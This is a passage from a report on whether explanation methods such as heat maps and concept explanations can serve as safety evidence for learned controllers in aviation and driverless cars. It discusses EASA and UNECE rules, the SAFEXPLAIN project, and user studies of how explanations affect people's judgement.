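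EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability. Learning assurance is the evidence that the data, training and testing produced a model that performs as intended. The agency considers explanations impractical without confidence in that performance. An applicant therefore cannot substitute convincing heat maps for test results.

These expectations are still changing. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). These additions cover many of the learned controllers in earlier sections. EASA published the draft on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August.

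EASA is also preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). In its status paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context", which leaves the choice of method open. According to EASA, the framework should later allow the use of AI in aviation domains beyond those the Act identifies.

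EASA told the trade publication Halldale that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the first proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and does not permit learning during operation. The experimental TU Delft flight controller would not meet the restriction on learning, because its weights kept changing in flight. This restriction also makes attributions easier to use as evidence, since an analysis of a network still applies later if the network has not changed.

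The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions if people cannot understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. A heat map would hardly satisfy that demand, because it summarises how an output depends on its inputs but does not show the processing in between.

### What road-vehicle rules ask

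The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The rules are meant to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public by ensuring vehicles meet rigorous safety standards, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

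The manufacturer has to supply most of the argument that the system is safe. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation requires a safety management system, validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The summary does not mention attribution or any other method of explanation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

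A manufacturer could include attributions in such a safety case, but would have to argue that they are relevant. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still under review in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper from the same month points out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

Explainability has since entered the discussion of the next phase. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan is concerned that these systems' decisions are hard to see into, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan suggests identifying the issues first, then discussing possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amending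 the rules.

The same month, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers instead operate an AI management system covering data, model development, validation, changes and monitoring. This would regulate AI through a company's processes rather than technical requirements, avoiding product-specific AI tests and reapproval of every model update. Attribution might then be one of the company's internal checks, which would make the quality of the attributions harder for outsiders to judge.

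The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. Its list of possible chapters includes the safety case, validation and data recording, but not explainability.

Voluntary standards also rely on structured arguments. Omeiza and Kunze describe UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, as a safety-case approach. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the evidence for an assurance argument. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a broader technical specification, describes methods for meeting different groups' explainability objectives and explains when they apply. An engineer could use it to choose a method, but would still have to test the result on the controller.

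### What SAFEXPLAIN delivered

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to make AI compatible with the safety practices of critical embedded systems. It produced guidelines, software libraries and tools, and applied them to case studies in space, road vehicles and railways. AIKO led the space study, and its *SAFEXPLAIN* describes the results from the company's viewpoint.

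In that study, a neural network estimated a satellite's position and orientation from camera images while a simulated spacecraft approached it. The surrounding system added redundancy, diagnostics and a supervising safety function. In a live demonstration, the team introduced sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, and the safety function continuously assessed whether docking was still feasible.

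AIKO presents this demonstration as explainable AI in action, but it mainly supports a claim about detecting faults and does not test whether an explanation of the network's estimate is faithful. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number and variety of the faults and on how often the diagnostics raise false alarms, which AIKO does not report. The project's design is still instructive because it includes redundancy and supervision for when the network is wrong, so its safety argument does not require anyone to understand the network completely.

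### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

A faithful attribution can support justified trust only if the people who see it draw the right conclusions. Researchers usually check faithfulness by computation and usefulness with user studies. Omeiza and Kunze note that work on autonomous driving has mostly relied on user studies, so an explanation that people find helpful may never have been tested for faithfulness.

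In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps with 133 people recruited online. They trained three agents to play Ms Pac-Man, one rewarded with the normal game score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one penalised heavily when a ghost caught it. Participants watched short video summaries of the agents' play.

The study's video summaries showed either randomly sampled moments or important ones, meaning those where the agent's predicted rewards differed greatly between actions. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps laid over the video. The maps came from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, not integrated gradients.

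To measure appropriate trust, Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two agents they would choose to play for them. The researchers knew from 10,000 recorded steps which agent scored higher. In a separate task, participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones.

| Summary shown | Better agent chosen | Average score for selecting objects |
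|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random moments with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing important moments helped people more than adding maps did. In the first task, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the maps raised the share of correct choices from 54 to 65 per cent when the moments were random, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). When the moments were important, the maps made almost no difference.

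When the moments were chosen at random, participants who saw maps did worse at selecting objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.04 for a test in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence of harm because it was one of several comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a map is harmless.

The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies, which was a more demanding task. Among people who saw important moments, those who also had maps wrote somewhat more accurate descriptions, with an average score of 2.13 compared with 1.50 for those without maps (p = 0.088). They more often recognised that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

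Many participants made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the object task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people preferred an agent that had not yet learned which information mattered, because its highlighting was spread widely and they assumed that it considered more information. A faithful map could therefore have increased trust in the worse agent.

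Kenny and colleagues found a clearer benefit from explanations in words. In their online study, 120 people followed reconstructions of the three situations from the car tests. One group saw the concept explanations and the other saw generic ones, and both then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken account. The average rating was 3.37 with concept explanations and 5.46 with generic ones, a large difference relative to the spread of the answers.

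The format may explain some of the contrast with the Pac-Man study. The phrase "Approaching stopped vehicle" gives a possible reason directly, while the viewer of a heat map has to work out what the bright patch shows and why it matters. But the studies also used different tasks and measures, so they don't show that concepts are generally better than heat maps.

The car study also selected situations in which the explanation corrected a mistake. With an average precision of 23 per cent, the concept classifier would often suggest a wrong concept, and the study did not measure how people respond when it does. They might reject a correct account of the car's behaviour in favour of a false one. To test whether the explanations produce justified trust, researchers could include wrong explanations and ask people to predict the car's next action or decide when to take control.

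The concept names can also mislead, though less obviously. Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the planner's choice depends only on the concept scores. That does not guarantee that the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" measures only stopped vehicles, and the low precision suggests that it often measures something else.

In the real car, the explanation's low cyclist reading led the safety driver to start engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The later discovery that the planner was missing inputs justified this caution. The driver was trained and on a closed course, with an engineer and a researcher in the car, so a commuter might respond differently.

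### Whether to count attributions as safety evidence

The cyclist case is the best argument for counting attributions as evidence. The car had a perfect record in those tests, and more tests of the same kind would have lengthened that record without revealing that the planner ignored cyclists. Examining what the planner relied on pointed to the fault before anyone was hurt. Engineers can compute attributions for thousands of recorded scenes, far more than they could investigate by hand, and can apply the same analysis to the recorded inputs after an accident. A regulator who ignored these results would lose some of the few clues about behaviour in untested conditions.

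One objection is that an attribution seems either too weak or unnecessary. On its own, it cannot reliably show how the controller would respond to a change, and a different baseline may reverse the ranking of inputs. Once engineers have run the relevant intervention, the result supports the claim directly and the attribution adds almost nothing. A persuasive heat map may also lead a reviewer to accept a safety case that lacks the necessary tests.

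Attributions are too weak to support claims about what a controller relies on. If a reviewer deleted every attribution from the safety case, the remaining tests and proofs should still support each claim.

However, a safety case also has to show that engineers searched competently for hazards, and attributions can help show this. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found an existing fault. Engineers can measure how likely a search is to find one with data staining, which Omeiza and Kunze list among the tests of faithfulness. They plant a misleading cue in the training data, such as a coloured mark that always appears when the car should brake, and confirm by intervention that the trained network relies on it. They then give the network to analysts who don't know about the cue, to see whether they find it.

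Suppose the analysts find 90 per cent of such planted faults and never report one in a sound controller. If a new controller is as likely to be faulty as sound, a search that finds nothing reduces the probability of a fault from 50 to about 9 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than 20 sensible-looking maps, because the engineers have measured how often the search misses a fault. The figure holds only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but a planted coloured mark is probably easier to find than a real fault such as a planner's missing response to cyclists.
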